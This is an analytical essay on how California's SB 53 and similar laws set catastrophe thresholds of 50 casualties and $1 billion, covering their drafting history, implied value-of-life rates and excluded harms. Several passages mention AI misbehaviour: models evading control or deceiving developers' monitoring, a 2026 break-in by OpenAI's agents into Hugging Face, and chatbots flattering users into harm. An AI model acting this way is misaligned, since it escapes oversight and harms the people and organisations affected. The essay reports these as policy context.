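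This table does not support the criticism that SB 53 undervalues life. It gives some support to the opposite criticism, that SB 53 lets very costly attacks on property go unexamined, though SB 53's money threshold is only about a tenth of the one at the top of the British scale.

### How much an injury counts

SB 53 is more unusual in counting a serious injury the same as a death. For the other scales, we can work out what fraction of a death an injury is worth by dividing the number of deaths needed for a grade by the number of injuries needed for the same grade, or by comparing the prices of an injury and a death where officials state them.

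| Scale or rule | Injury counted | Fraction of a death |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Serious injury | 1 |
| UK, scores 2 to 5 | Any casualty, including illness and mental health | About 0.5 |
| China | Serious injury, including acute industrial poisoning | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| EU | On-site injury with at least 24 hours in hospital | 0.17 |
| US Department of Transportation | Serious injury, grade 3 | 0.105 |
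| Switzerland | Life-threatening injury | 0.1 |
| Switzerland | Serious injury | 0.01 |

These categories differ, and the British one is so broad that its fraction looks generous. Still, among the scales here, only SB 53's counts a serious injury as equal to a death. On the Swiss scale, 51 serious injuries come to about CHF 2.6 million, or $3 million, far below the top of its lowest class. SB 53's casualty test is therefore strict by international standards when most victims survive.

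### What limits the comparison

The rules' different purposes explain much of the range. The Chinese and European rules deal with accidents that have already happened, and officials want to hear about many of them, so the thresholds are low. The Swiss and British scales help governments plan for events that may never happen, and SB 53 sets out which possible events companies must assess in advance. A low money threshold in a reporting rule leads to extra reports, but in SB 53 it would require developers to analyze many more scenarios.

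National income and the date also affect how low a rate looks. The top-grade rate set by China's State Council, 3.3 million yuan, was worth about $440,000 in 2007, when output per person was roughly $2,700 in China and $48,000 in the United States. Scaled up to American income with an elasticity of 1, that is about $7.8 million. By 2024 output per person was about $13,000 in China and $85,000 in the United States, so the same rate scaled up to only about $3 million. Income can't explain the gap between the Swiss price and the American figures, however, because Switzerland has higher output per person than the United States.

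The rules also differ in which economic losses they count. China counts only direct economic loss, and the EU's two amounts cover damage to property. The older British method scored the effect on the whole economy but left out repair costs. The Swiss method counts property losses and lost output as separate indicators and adds them. If an accident's total cost were three times its direct loss, China's top-grade rate would rise from $0.5 million to about $1.4 million per death, still far below SB 53's.

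The British rates are the least precise. A score of 3 covers £100 million to just under £1 billion and 41 to 200 deaths, so the implied rate within that band ranges from £0.5 million to £24 million per death. SB 53's rate of $20 million per death, about £15 million, falls within that range. It looks high on the British scale only if we compare it with the rates at the start of each band, but that is the fair comparison for a law whose duties begin at a threshold.

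## Whether the numbers were chosen as a price

Switzerland's disaster scale shows what a deliberate price per life looks like on paper. The Federal Office for Civil Protection states the value in francs, names the research behind it, and raises deaths and money in step from one severity class to the next. Those features suggest three tests for any pair of numbers in an AI law:

- **Recorded reason:** did anyone involved in the drafting explain why the figure is 50 people or $1 billion?
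- **Cited value:** did they refer to a value of a statistical life (VSL) or another estimate of what a death is worth?
- **Joint revision:** when they changed one number, did they change the other in proportion?

A recorded reason for the numbers would settle whether drafters chose them as a price, and a cited dollar value per casualty would nearly settle it. Whether drafters revised the two thresholds together is weaker evidence. A drafter who believed in $10 million per casualty would halve the dollar threshold when halving the casualty threshold, but one who had decided that $10 million was too low would change only one of them. A change to one threshold alone therefore counts against a deliberate price only if nobody explains the new rate.

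### SB 1047 started with separate tests

California's vetoed SB 1047 at first applied a casualty test to some harms and a dollar test to others. In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, "mass casualties" was the test only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model committed autonomously had to cause at least $500 million of damage. No type of harm had both tests, so the bill's drafters did not need to work out how many deaths were equivalent to $500 million.

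This supports the theory that the implied exchange rate is a by-product of one decision about weapons and another about cyberattacks. The drafters also took their list of dangers from elsewhere. Nathan Calvin worked on the bill as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored it. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the bill tried to address the same three categories of risk as President Biden's executive order on AI: weapons, severe cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control.

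The bill's early wording covered autonomous crime involving bodily harm, theft or property damage, but only if the model did at least $500 million of damage. If a court had counted the value of lives as damage, 37 deaths would have met that threshold at the Transportation Department's 2024 VSL of $13.7 million. Otherwise, an AI agent that killed 1,000 people without damaging any property would have fallen outside the definition.

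On June 18, 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed adding "mass casualties or" before both $500 million tests. That amendment made lives and money alternatives for the same kind of harm, which is the form SB 53 later took. The committee argued at length for some of its other amendments, including one that let the state update the computing thresholds and one that removed an exemption for models that developers certified as safe, but its explanation doesn't mention the mass-casualty amendment.

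The committee's concern about another clause suggests a motive for counting deaths as well as dollars. It pointed out that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. A test based only on dollars could have missed the same robot. The committee may simply have wanted the bill to cover mass killings by AI systems, which would not have required deciding what each death was worth.

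One clause in SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" put lives and money on a common scale by including other grave harms "of comparable severity" to those listed. To apply it, a developer would have had to treat mass casualties and $500 million in damage as roughly similar in gravity. The bill came no closer to stating an equivalence, and because it gave no number for "mass casualties", the clause still implied no price per life. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such clause.

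### The argument over $500 million

People who discussed the $500 million figure in 2024 mostly asked whether it was large enough to count as a catastrophe. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast panel recorded before the June amendments, the policy researcher Dean Ball argued that it was "not as big as it sounds", since knocking out a wastewater plant's computers for a couple of days might cost that much. He also complained that the bill did not adjust the figure for inflation. Another panelist, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, wondered whether the threshold should be $500 million or $2 billion. The host, Nathan Labenz, thought most people would want the government to step in at a lower level of harm than the bill required.

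A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made a point similar to Ball's by listing past hacks that exceeded the threshold, including the destructive malware NotPetya. The CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, objected in August that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns.

All of these people were measuring the dollar test against cyberattacks, the harm the drafters had originally attached it to. If anyone had thought of $500 million as the value of a certain number of lives, the natural objection would have been that it was too much or too little per death.

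By June 18, the bill's text called for adjusting its dollar amounts every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, while leaving the casualty test unchanged. This indexing doesn't show whether anyone had a price in mind, because a drafter might want to protect either a price or an arbitrary sum from inflation.

Calvin had reasons for other numbers in the bill. When his interviewer asked whether the computing threshold was arbitrary, he compared it to a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, which could have been 63 or 72 but has to be clear. He explained that 10^26 operations matched the executive order and marked the next generation of models. The requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train would spare small companies, and he doubted that a state law could stop the spread of a dangerous model that was cheap to make.

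The Assembly committee also justified the computing threshold by noting that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth as much computing power, and it compared the figure with the European Union's. There was therefore a public justification for the numbers that determined which models the bill covered, but in the same pages the committee only restated the $500 million and described the bill as aimed at "extreme cases".

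### How SB 53 went from 100 people to 50

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in the following session. By July 2025, the bill had a number where SB 1047 had used "mass casualties". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the tests as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The dollar figure was double that in SB 1047. The increase may have been a response to critics such as Ball, or a new choice for a bill with different duties.

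The committee proposed seven groups of amendments in July, and none of them concerned the size of a catastrophe. It explained that a new $100 million revenue threshold was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The bill also listed factors for the Attorney General to consider when updating the definition of a "large developer", including thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders could verify that a company met the definition. Legislators were thinking carefully about how to choose the threshold for companies, rather than the one for catastrophes.

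The September 5 text of SB 53 lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people but kept the dollar threshold at $1 billion, which doubled the implied exchange rate from $10 million to $20 million per casualty. To keep the old rate, the drafters would have had to cut the dollar threshold to $500 million, the figure in SB 1047. The bill therefore fails the joint-revision test, unless someone had decided on a higher price.

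The California Legislature's (2025) third-reading analysis lists 13 recent amendments, but not the cut in the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the same 13 in September and described them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". A lower threshold widens the bill, so the cut would not have belonged in a list of concessions. Its absence is weak evidence that the legislature had no reason for the cut, though it does rule out the idea that the legislature advertised the cut as a favor to industry.

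The September text also required the casualties or losses to come from a single incident, whereas the July text had allowed a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose an attacker releases a toxin in three cities, killing 40 people in each. Under the July text, the attacks could count as one scheme with 120 deaths. Under the September text, a court might treat them as three incidents of 40 deaths, none of which meets even the lower threshold. Halving the casualty threshold may have been partial compensation for this narrowing.

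That explanation doesn't account for the dollar test, which also lost the words "scheme, or course of conduct" but wasn't lowered. Supporters of the bill may have cared more about deaths than about money, or they may have wanted both thresholds lowered and obtained only one reduction. The lists of amendments don't show which is true.

The committee's summaries also suggest that its staff weren't calculating a price. The July summary described catastrophic risks as those that would cause "more than 100 deaths", and the September summary changed this to "more than 50 deaths", although both versions of the bill counted serious injuries too. Anyone calculating a rate would have had to notice the injuries, because the Transportation Department's scale values a serious injury at only about a tenth of a death. Legislators who relied on the summaries would have thought the bill set a higher threshold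 than it did.

### What supporters and opponents fought over

The letters quoted in the third-reading analysis do not discuss where the line for a catastrophe should fall either. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, described the bill's target as risks that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" and praised the bill's exemptions for smaller developers.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and they disputed several of its other numbers. They objected to the $500 million revenue threshold because small companies can also build dangerous models. They called the $1 million penalty excessive for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to be more flexible.

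These numbers cost companies money or decide which companies have duties. The trade groups had much less reason to care whether a catastrophe began at 51 casualties or 101, because a model that can help an attacker kill 60 people can probably help one kill 110, and the developer would have to write the same framework and publish the same summaries either way. The casualty threshold was hardly worth contesting, so nobody had to defend it in public. That could explain why the reason for choosing 50 is hard to find, even if there was one.

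The analysis also estimates the bill's cost to the state, including low millions of dollars a year for the Office of Emergency Services. Estimating government spending doesn't require valuing the deaths that the law might prevent, so a missing VSL is far less surprising here than it would be in a federal agency's analysis of a major safety rule.

### The same numbers in other places

The table lists the versions in date order. The first column gives the date of the text, of the analysis that describes it, or of the signature.

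| Date | Text | Casualty test | Dollar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | SB 1047, Senate version | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime only |
| June 18, 2024 | SB 1047, with the Assembly committee's amendments | "Mass casualties", for all three | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime |
| February 2025 | xAI's draft framework | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
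| July 2025 | SB 53 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| September 5, 2025 | SB 53, the figures later enacted | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
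| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

New York's first version had almost the same figures as SB 53's July text. The two bills were before their legislatures in the same year, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* treated them as similar proposals. Governor Hochul signed New York's version, with a casualty threshold of 100, about three months after California enacted a threshold of 50. Another three months later, New York's legislators adopted California's whole definition almost word for word, including its lower casualty threshold.

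Illinois then reused the definition too, so the three laws are not evidence that three legislatures independently judged 50 casualties to be as grave as a $1 billion loss. New York and Illinois may have had good reasons for copying, since developers prefer one standard to three, but those reasons would apply whatever California's numbers were. To learn why the figures are 50 and $1 billion, a researcher has to look at what happened in Sacramento in the summer of 2025.

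xAI paired 100 with $1 billion in a February 2025 draft of its risk framework, before SB 53's July text. The draft gives no reason for either number, although it gives reference points for others. For example, it lists the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, beside a sample limit of 15% on a virology test.

Some of the wording is also similar. xAI wrote of a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" and SB 53 of a "foreseeable and material risk". But "foreseeable" is a common legal term, and xAI counted only deaths, while the bill also counted serious injuries. The dates show only that the pair of numbers was in circulation at least five months before the July analysis. California's drafters might have seen xAI's document, both might have drawn on an earlier text, or the two groups might have chosen the same round numbers independently.

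### Which explanation fits best

Coincidence is more likely than it seems, because drafters choose from a small set of round numbers. All the exact figures in the table are a 1 or a 5 followed by zeros. So are SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, its maximum penalty of $1 million, and the earlier versions of both, $100 million and $10 million. Among numbers of this form, the next one below 100 is 50.

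The menu also limits the possible exchange rates. Dividing one such number by another always gives a result that begins with 1, 2 or 5, so there are only ten possible rates from $1 million to $1 billion per person: $1 million, $2 million, $5 million, $10 million and so on. Two of them, $10 million and $20 million, are within a factor of two of the Transportation Department's $13.7 million. If all ten were equally likely, a drafter who never thought about the value of life would land that close a fifth of the time. The resemblance between $20 million and the official values is therefore poor evidence of a deliberate price.

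A drafter working from the value of a statistical life would probably have chosen different numbers. At $13.7 million per death, $1 billion equals 73 deaths, and the nearest round number is 75. A drafter using official methods would also have counted a serious injury as a fraction of a death instead of treating the two as equal.

The best evidence that the drafters chose the numbers as a price is the September change, which raised the implied rate from below the federal figure to above it. They may have wanted to avoid criticism that the July text undervalued Californians' lives, but a simpler explanation is that they wanted the law to cover smaller attacks.

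The best-documented explanation is that the thresholds came from a list of scenarios the drafters wanted to cover. The Senate version of SB 1047 had a casualty test for weapons and a dollar test for cyberattacks, so the two numbers began as tests for different scenarios. A preference for round numbers explains the particular values, and New York and Illinois borrowed theirs. Bargaining probably played some part in September 2025, when legislators made more than a dozen changes at once, but the published lists of changes don't show what anyone gave up in return for the lower casualty test. The idea that drafters deliberately set a price on a life has the least support, because it needs an extra assumption that none of the published explanations of the amendments supports.

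### No price recorded and no price intended

The evidence supports saying that the published lists of amendments to SB 53 give no reason for the cut from 100 to 50, but it doesn't show that California's legislators never considered the value of a life. Drafters talk to sponsors, economists and one another in meetings that have no public record, and a staff member could have quickly checked the ratio against a federal VSL without mentioning it in an analysis.

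The strength of the claim should vary with the text. xAI's draft is only eight pages long, so we can be confident that the company published no reason in it. New York and Illinois used copied wording, so very likely nobody there set the rate independently. California's committee usually explained its other thresholds, so its silence on this one is only mildly informative.

A reason for the numbers could still turn up in recordings of the hearings, the files of Wiener's office, or the June 2025 report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group Newsom convened after his veto. The committee said SB 53 was meant to implement that report. The passages trade groups quoted from it concern which developers to regulate and how much detail about vulnerabilities to publish.

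Wiener wrote both California bills, and Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, so they would know whether $20 million was a deliberate choice. A journalist or legislator could ask them why the casualty threshold fell in September 2025, why the dollar threshold didn't, and whether anyone divided one by the other before the vote.

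## Which harms the two tests count and leave out

SB 53 covers only certain conduct by a model, so many disasters fall outside it regardless of their casualties or losses. Suppose a model helps someone build a truck bomb like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. That death toll is more than three times what the casualty test requires, but the bombing would not count, because SB 53's list of weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and a human carried out the attack.

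### What the model has to do

Harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with one of those weapons, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or one of four crimes without meaningful human oversight. The July 2025 draft of the bill covered more conduct. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, lists assisting in a cyberattack and committing crimes with "limited human intervention" among the dangerous capabilities.

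The change matters most for hacking. If a gang uses a model to write ransomware and itself directs an attack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 patients, the enacted definition doesn't cover the deaths. It would cover them if an unsupervised agent had done the same thing. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still cited a model's ability to write malware as a reason for concern.

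The four crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. The July draft had extortion, theft and any "serious or violent felony", a category that includes arson in California. The enacted list leaves out arson and other property destruction, even though the dollar test counts property damage. If an unsupervised agent burned down a $2 billion factory by overheating its machinery, the fire would count only if the agent had also launched a cyberattack or evaded control.

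Accidents are mostly missing too. If an AI system's dosing errors killed 60 people in a hospital, the deaths would resemble manslaughter more than murder, and manslaughter isn't on the list. Evading control is the broadest category because it doesn't require a crime. If the dosing system had kept running after its operator tried to shut it off, the deaths would probably count.

SB 53 also excludes three kinds of risk outright:

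- **Public information.** A developer isn't responsible for information that people can find in substantially similar form elsewhere, as long as the other source isn't a foundation model. It can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot.
- **Lawful federal activity.** A lawful military strike that kills 60 people with a model's help doesn't count.
- **Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

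The public-information exclusion fits a recommendation by Newsom's expert group that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that of older tools such as search engines. OpenAI applies a similar criterion in its *Preparedness Framework*, but compares its models with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays fixed, whereas California's exclusion lets a developer leave out more of what its model tells people as more dangerous material reaches the open web.

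### Injuries of the body and mind

The act doesn't define "serious injury", but two of its other provisions refer specifically to physical injury. In AGORA's copy, a theft of model weights becomes reportable if it causes "bodily injury", and the 24-hour reporting rule covers a risk of death or "serious physical injury". The casualty test uses neither "bodily" nor "physical". A lawyer could argue that legislators knew how to limit a provision to physical harm and chose not to here, so a severe psychological injury counts.

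The opposing argument is that "serious injury" appears right beside "death", which suggests physical harm of comparable gravity. But the act directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the broader reading. I still would not expect a developer to plan on the broader reading, because the conduct list rules out most psychological harm.

### Money, property and share prices

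The July draft's dollar test counted "damage to rights in money or property". By September it counted "damage to, or loss of, property", and a new definition made clear that property can be tangible or intangible. The committee gave no reason for the change, and its September analysis uses both wordings, so its staff may have thought they meant the same thing.

The new wording is clearer about theft, since the owner of a stolen painting has lost it even though it may be undamaged. Dropping "money" probably changes nothing, because theft is on the conduct list and the largest thefts are of money or something close to it. Dropping "rights" could matter more. A company locked out of its servers still owns them and they still work, so its loss is easier to describe as damage to a right than as damage to property.

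SB 53 also does not count a loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, as damage to or loss of property. The committee listed this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents. Without it, the dollar test would be very easy to meet, because a 1% fall in the shares of a trillion-dollar company is a $10 billion loss, and embarrassing news can cause a fall of that size.

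The rule excludes only falls in the value of equity, so theft of the shares themselves would still count. If a cyberattack crashed bond or cryptocurrency prices, a lawyer could argue that it damaged the holders' intangible property and that legislators would have excluded those losses too if they had wanted to. But the committee described the equity rule as a clarification, which supports the opposite view that falling prices never counted.

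OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses the term "economic damage", which would normally include lost sales, lost wages and the cost of delays. Its definition of severe harm does not exclude falls in share prices. OpenAI therefore counts more kinds of loss than California, but its threshold is far higher, at least $200 billion on the lowest natural reading.

### Four test cases

The table applies the enacted law, the July draft and OpenAI's framework to four invented cases. In the first three, an AI agent acts without human oversight.

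| Case | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53 in July 2025 | OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent steals $1.1 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange | Covered | Covered | Too small |
| An agent's cyberattack stops card payments for a week, costing shops $5 billion in sales and destroying $20 million of equipment | Probably not covered | Arguable | Right kind of loss, but too small |
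| An agent defrauds 10,000 people of $100,000 each in separate conversations | Not covered | Not covered, by one dollar | Too small |
| A chatbot causes severe psychological harm to 20,000 users over a year | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly large enough, but not a capability that OpenAI tracks |

A billion-dollar theft is realistic. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But if human hackers had used a frontier model as an assistant and directed it throughout, SB 53 would not cover the theft, whatever the amount.

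The $5 billion the shops lost in the outage is income they expected to earn, which is hard to call property they owned. The $20 million of equipment clearly counts but is only a fiftieth of the threshold. A lawyer for the state would have to argue that losing the use of a payment system is a loss of intangible property. That would have been easier to argue under the July draft, which protected "rights". If the outage also led to more than 50 deaths, perhaps because pharmacies couldn't dispense medicine, the casualty test would apply and nobody would need to settle the property question.

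The frauds add up to exactly $1 billion, so even the July draft would not have covered them. It would have covered them with one more victim, because it counted losses from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted law dropped that phrase and requires a single incident. A developer would say that 10,001 conversations are 10,001 incidents, and the deletion supports that reading. The Attorney General could answer that one agent ran one operation. The list of crimes also includes theft by false pretense, which con artists usually commit against one victim at a time. If each fraud were a separate incident, that item would rarely have any effect.

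The psychological harm doesn't qualify for several reasons, some more important than the meaning of "serious injury." The harm builds up over a year of conversations, so there is no single incident. The chatbot also does nothing on the conduct list, because encouraging a suicide is a crime in California but isn't one of the four crimes listed. Legislators had some warning of this problem, since the committee's analysis describes chatbots that use flattery to keep people engaged, as well as the intimate bonds that some users form with them.

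### Reports that need no death toll or sum

Under the enacted law, the only incidents developers must report when nobody is hurt and nothing is lost are certain deceptions a model uses to get around their monitoring. The July draft would also have required them to report any theft of a model's weights, harmful or not, and any loss of control that damaged property. Legislators then limited several categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", another of the changes they made for opponents. The whistleblower provisions still define critical safety incidents more broadly, to include a weight theft that causes any property loss. That definition helps determine which employees have protection, but it doesn't require the company to report anything.

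In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's AI safety law did not cover the hack, and Senator Wiener has called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in that exposes confidential data normally causes neither.

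OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes making any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, even without an injury. Neither company proposes lowering the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Lower thresholds would be a poor way to catch break-ins like this one, because the harm is a breach of security that may never have a meaningful dollar value.

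### The European Union's list of harms

The EU's AI Act relies on categories of serious harm and has no pair of numbers to divide. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers an event that leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
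- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough under the act, which requires no minimum financial loss. The act also defines "systemic risk", which triggers duties for the most capable general-purpose models, by large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Company documents have adopted this approach. One developer's framework in a comparison published by METR (2025) defines systemic risks by nearly the same list of effects, and its main categories are cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

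At least two of the four test cases, the chatbot and the frauds, could have different results under the EU's approach. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the act, counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health, so a developer could have to report the chatbot's effect on a single user. A large fraud could count as serious harm to property without anyone having to add up 10,000 losses. It is less clear whether the outage would count, because payments resumed after a week and the disruption may not be "irreversible".

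The EU doesn't imply a price per life, but it leaves companies to decide what "serious" means. A developer can check whether a loss exceeds $1 billion, at least after the event, but reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a $3 million loss is serious harm to property.

The code also gives companies 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Infrastructure probably has a shorter deadline than deaths because authorities have to act faster when a power grid is failing, rather than because Europe considers infrastructure more important than people.

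### Whether the numbers express a value

Some scholars, including Sunstein in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), argue that laws express what a society values as well as controlling behavior. On this view, California's statute treats 50 people and $1 billion as things of the same kind by putting them side by side, and that can offend people whatever the legislators intended.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research helps explain why pricing lives offends people. He calls an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money, a "taboo trade-off". In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on saving a sick boy or on other hospital needs. People thought worse of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once.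 When the alternative was saving another child, people thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide. If voters react to legislators the same way, a legislature has good reason to avoid calculating a price per life in public, even if the calculation would produce a better law.

The opposing view is that SB 53's definition only sets the law's scope. Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and nobody takes that to mean smaller disputes are worthless. The legal philosopher Matthew Adler has argued more generally that what a law expresses has no moral importance of its own and we should judge the law by its effects.

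The scope argument is stronger for SB 53, because reading the ratio as a statement of worth would make a law that protects more people look as if it valued them less. Suppose California cut the dollar test to $500 million and left the casualty test at 50. The implied exchange rate would fall from $20 million to $10 million per casualty, but the law would still cover every disaster it covers now, plus some additional cyberattacks.

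The expressive view still has force, because a law can also send a message through the harms it omits. Someone who lost $100,000 to an AI agent, or whose child a chatbot harmed, might reasonably see the definition as a judgment that such losses matter less. Legislators could answer that other laws deal with fraud and product safety. Sunstein thought that even a noble legal statement isn't worth making if its consequences are bad, so both sides should care whether the numbers change what companies do.

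### What developers assess

The best evidence comes from comparing the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote for regulators with its *Preparedness Framework*, whose thresholds are far higher. The warning signs in the two documents are almost the same, but they should differ a great deal if the thresholds determined what the company tests for. In both, the main warning sign for biological and chemical weapons is that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the highest level for cyberattacks has nearly identical wording.

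The governance framework also covers risks that SB 53's conduct list leaves out, including help for human hackers and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. Harmful manipulation is one of the EU code's categories. In describing how it identifies risks, OpenAI gives no example of a scenario it set aside because too few people would die.

Anthropic's practice also follows categories of risk. Anthropic says its SB 53 compliance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control. Its June 2026 proposal for new legislation would require testing for four risks, one of which is automated research and development that could speed up or amplify the other three. The proposal's main text replaces the two numbers with "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53's.

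When companies leave a risk out, they tend to give reasons unrelated to its size. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, reported that Anthropic left out highly persuasive AI because experts did not yet understand the risk well enough. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would handle manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

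The size of a harm could still matter earlier, when OpenAI decides which capabilities to track most closely. A capability must meet five criteria, including that it could plausibly lead to severe harm and that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The latter would tend to exclude slow damage, such as the chatbot's effect on its users. A threshold in the thousands of deaths makes it easier to leave out a capability that could kill dozens, and the public documents might not show that this had happened.

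*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the numbers have much influence. It scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds used subjective words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. The study predates SB 53's entry into force, so it can't show how companies responded to the law. Its results suggest that they were already focused on a short list of familiar dangers, and that the similar list in California's definition gave them little reason to change.

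## How location and income change the dollar test

SB 53's casualty test gives 51 deaths in Kabul the same weight as 51 deaths in Palo Alto. Its dollar test measures property damage, and similar property is worth very different amounts in different places. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent hijacks a dam's controls and floods the valley below. If homes there are worth $500,000 each, the flood does $1 billion of damage once it destroys 2,000 of them. If they are worth $10,000 each, it has to destroy 100,000 homes to do the same damage. With four people per home, the flood would leave 8,000 people homeless in the first case and 400,000 in the second.

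The act doesn't say how to value damaged property. Courts often use market value or cost of repair. Using cost of repair would raise the damage total in poorer places, where an old house may be worth much less than a sound replacement costs. This would narrow the gap between the two valleys but not close it, because labor and materials are also cheaper in poor countries.

### Whether the harm has to fall in California

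Nothing in AGORA's copy of SB 53 limits where the harm must occur. The casualty test refers to "people", not Californians, and the act's definition of property doesn't mention location. The legislature's findings mention Californians when describing AI's benefits, but only "the public" when describing its risks. On a plain reading, a flood in Pakistan counts the same as one in Sacramento.

Courts generally presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, but that presumption mostly concerns the conduct a law regulates. SB 53 regulates what a company writes, publishes and reports, which the company can do in San Francisco wherever the disaster would strike. New York or Illinois could still limit its own law's reach in a separate clause, so whether the law covers harm abroad depends on the whole statute.

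Under SB 53, California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. If an incident poses imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert whichever authority is appropriate, which could be a foreign one.

### An earthquake and two fires

Two disasters from 2025 show how much the tests' results can differ. Neither involved AI, so neither could count under SB 53, but both have published figures for deaths and damage.

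On August 31, 2025, an earthquake in eastern Afghanistan killed around 2,000 people and did $183 million of damage to buildings and infrastructure, according to the World Bank's *Damage from Earthquake in Afghanistan Estimated at $183 Million* (2025). In January 2025, the Palisades and Eaton fires burned in Los Angeles County. The Los Angeles County Medical Examiner's *Wildfires Update 31st Death Related to the January Wildfires Confirmed* (2025) puts the death toll at 31. *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), from the global disaster database EM-DAT, puts the economic loss at $53 billion.

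| | Afghan earthquake | Los Angeles fires |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 2,000 | 31 |
| Recorded loss | $183 million | $53 billion |
| Deaths as a multiple of 50 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Loss as a multiple of $1 billion | 0.18 | 53 |
| Loss per death | About $92,000 | About $1.7 billion |

The gap in dollar losses between the fires and the earthquake reflects the value of the buildings more than their number. Los Angeles County's *Eaton Palisades Fires Anniversary Fact Sheet* lists 6,837 structures destroyed in the Palisades Fire alone. The earthquake damaged or destroyed over 8,300 homes, according to UNDP's *Joint Rapid Recovery Needs Assessment Report* (2025). The same report estimates total damage and losses from the earthquake at $86.8 million. Even if all of that had been damage to homes, the average would be about $10,500 per home.

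The two estimates for Afghanistan also show how uncertain a dollar figure can be in a poor country. Within three months, official bodies had published totals of $183 million and $86.8 million for the same earthquake, one from a remote model and the other from an assessment of recovery needs. The death counts range only from 1,992 to about 2,200. For a disaster near $1 billion, a twofold disagreement about damage could determine whether SB 53 covers it.

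### Where deaths and losses fall

The pattern holds across thousands of disasters. *Economic Losses, Poverty and Disasters 1998-2017*, by UNISDR (the UN's disaster-risk office) and CRED, covers floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural disasters that killed 1.3 million people and caused $2.9 trillion in recorded losses. High-income countries had 9% of the deaths and 65% of the losses, while low- and lower-middle-income countries had 68% of the deaths and about 9% of the losses.

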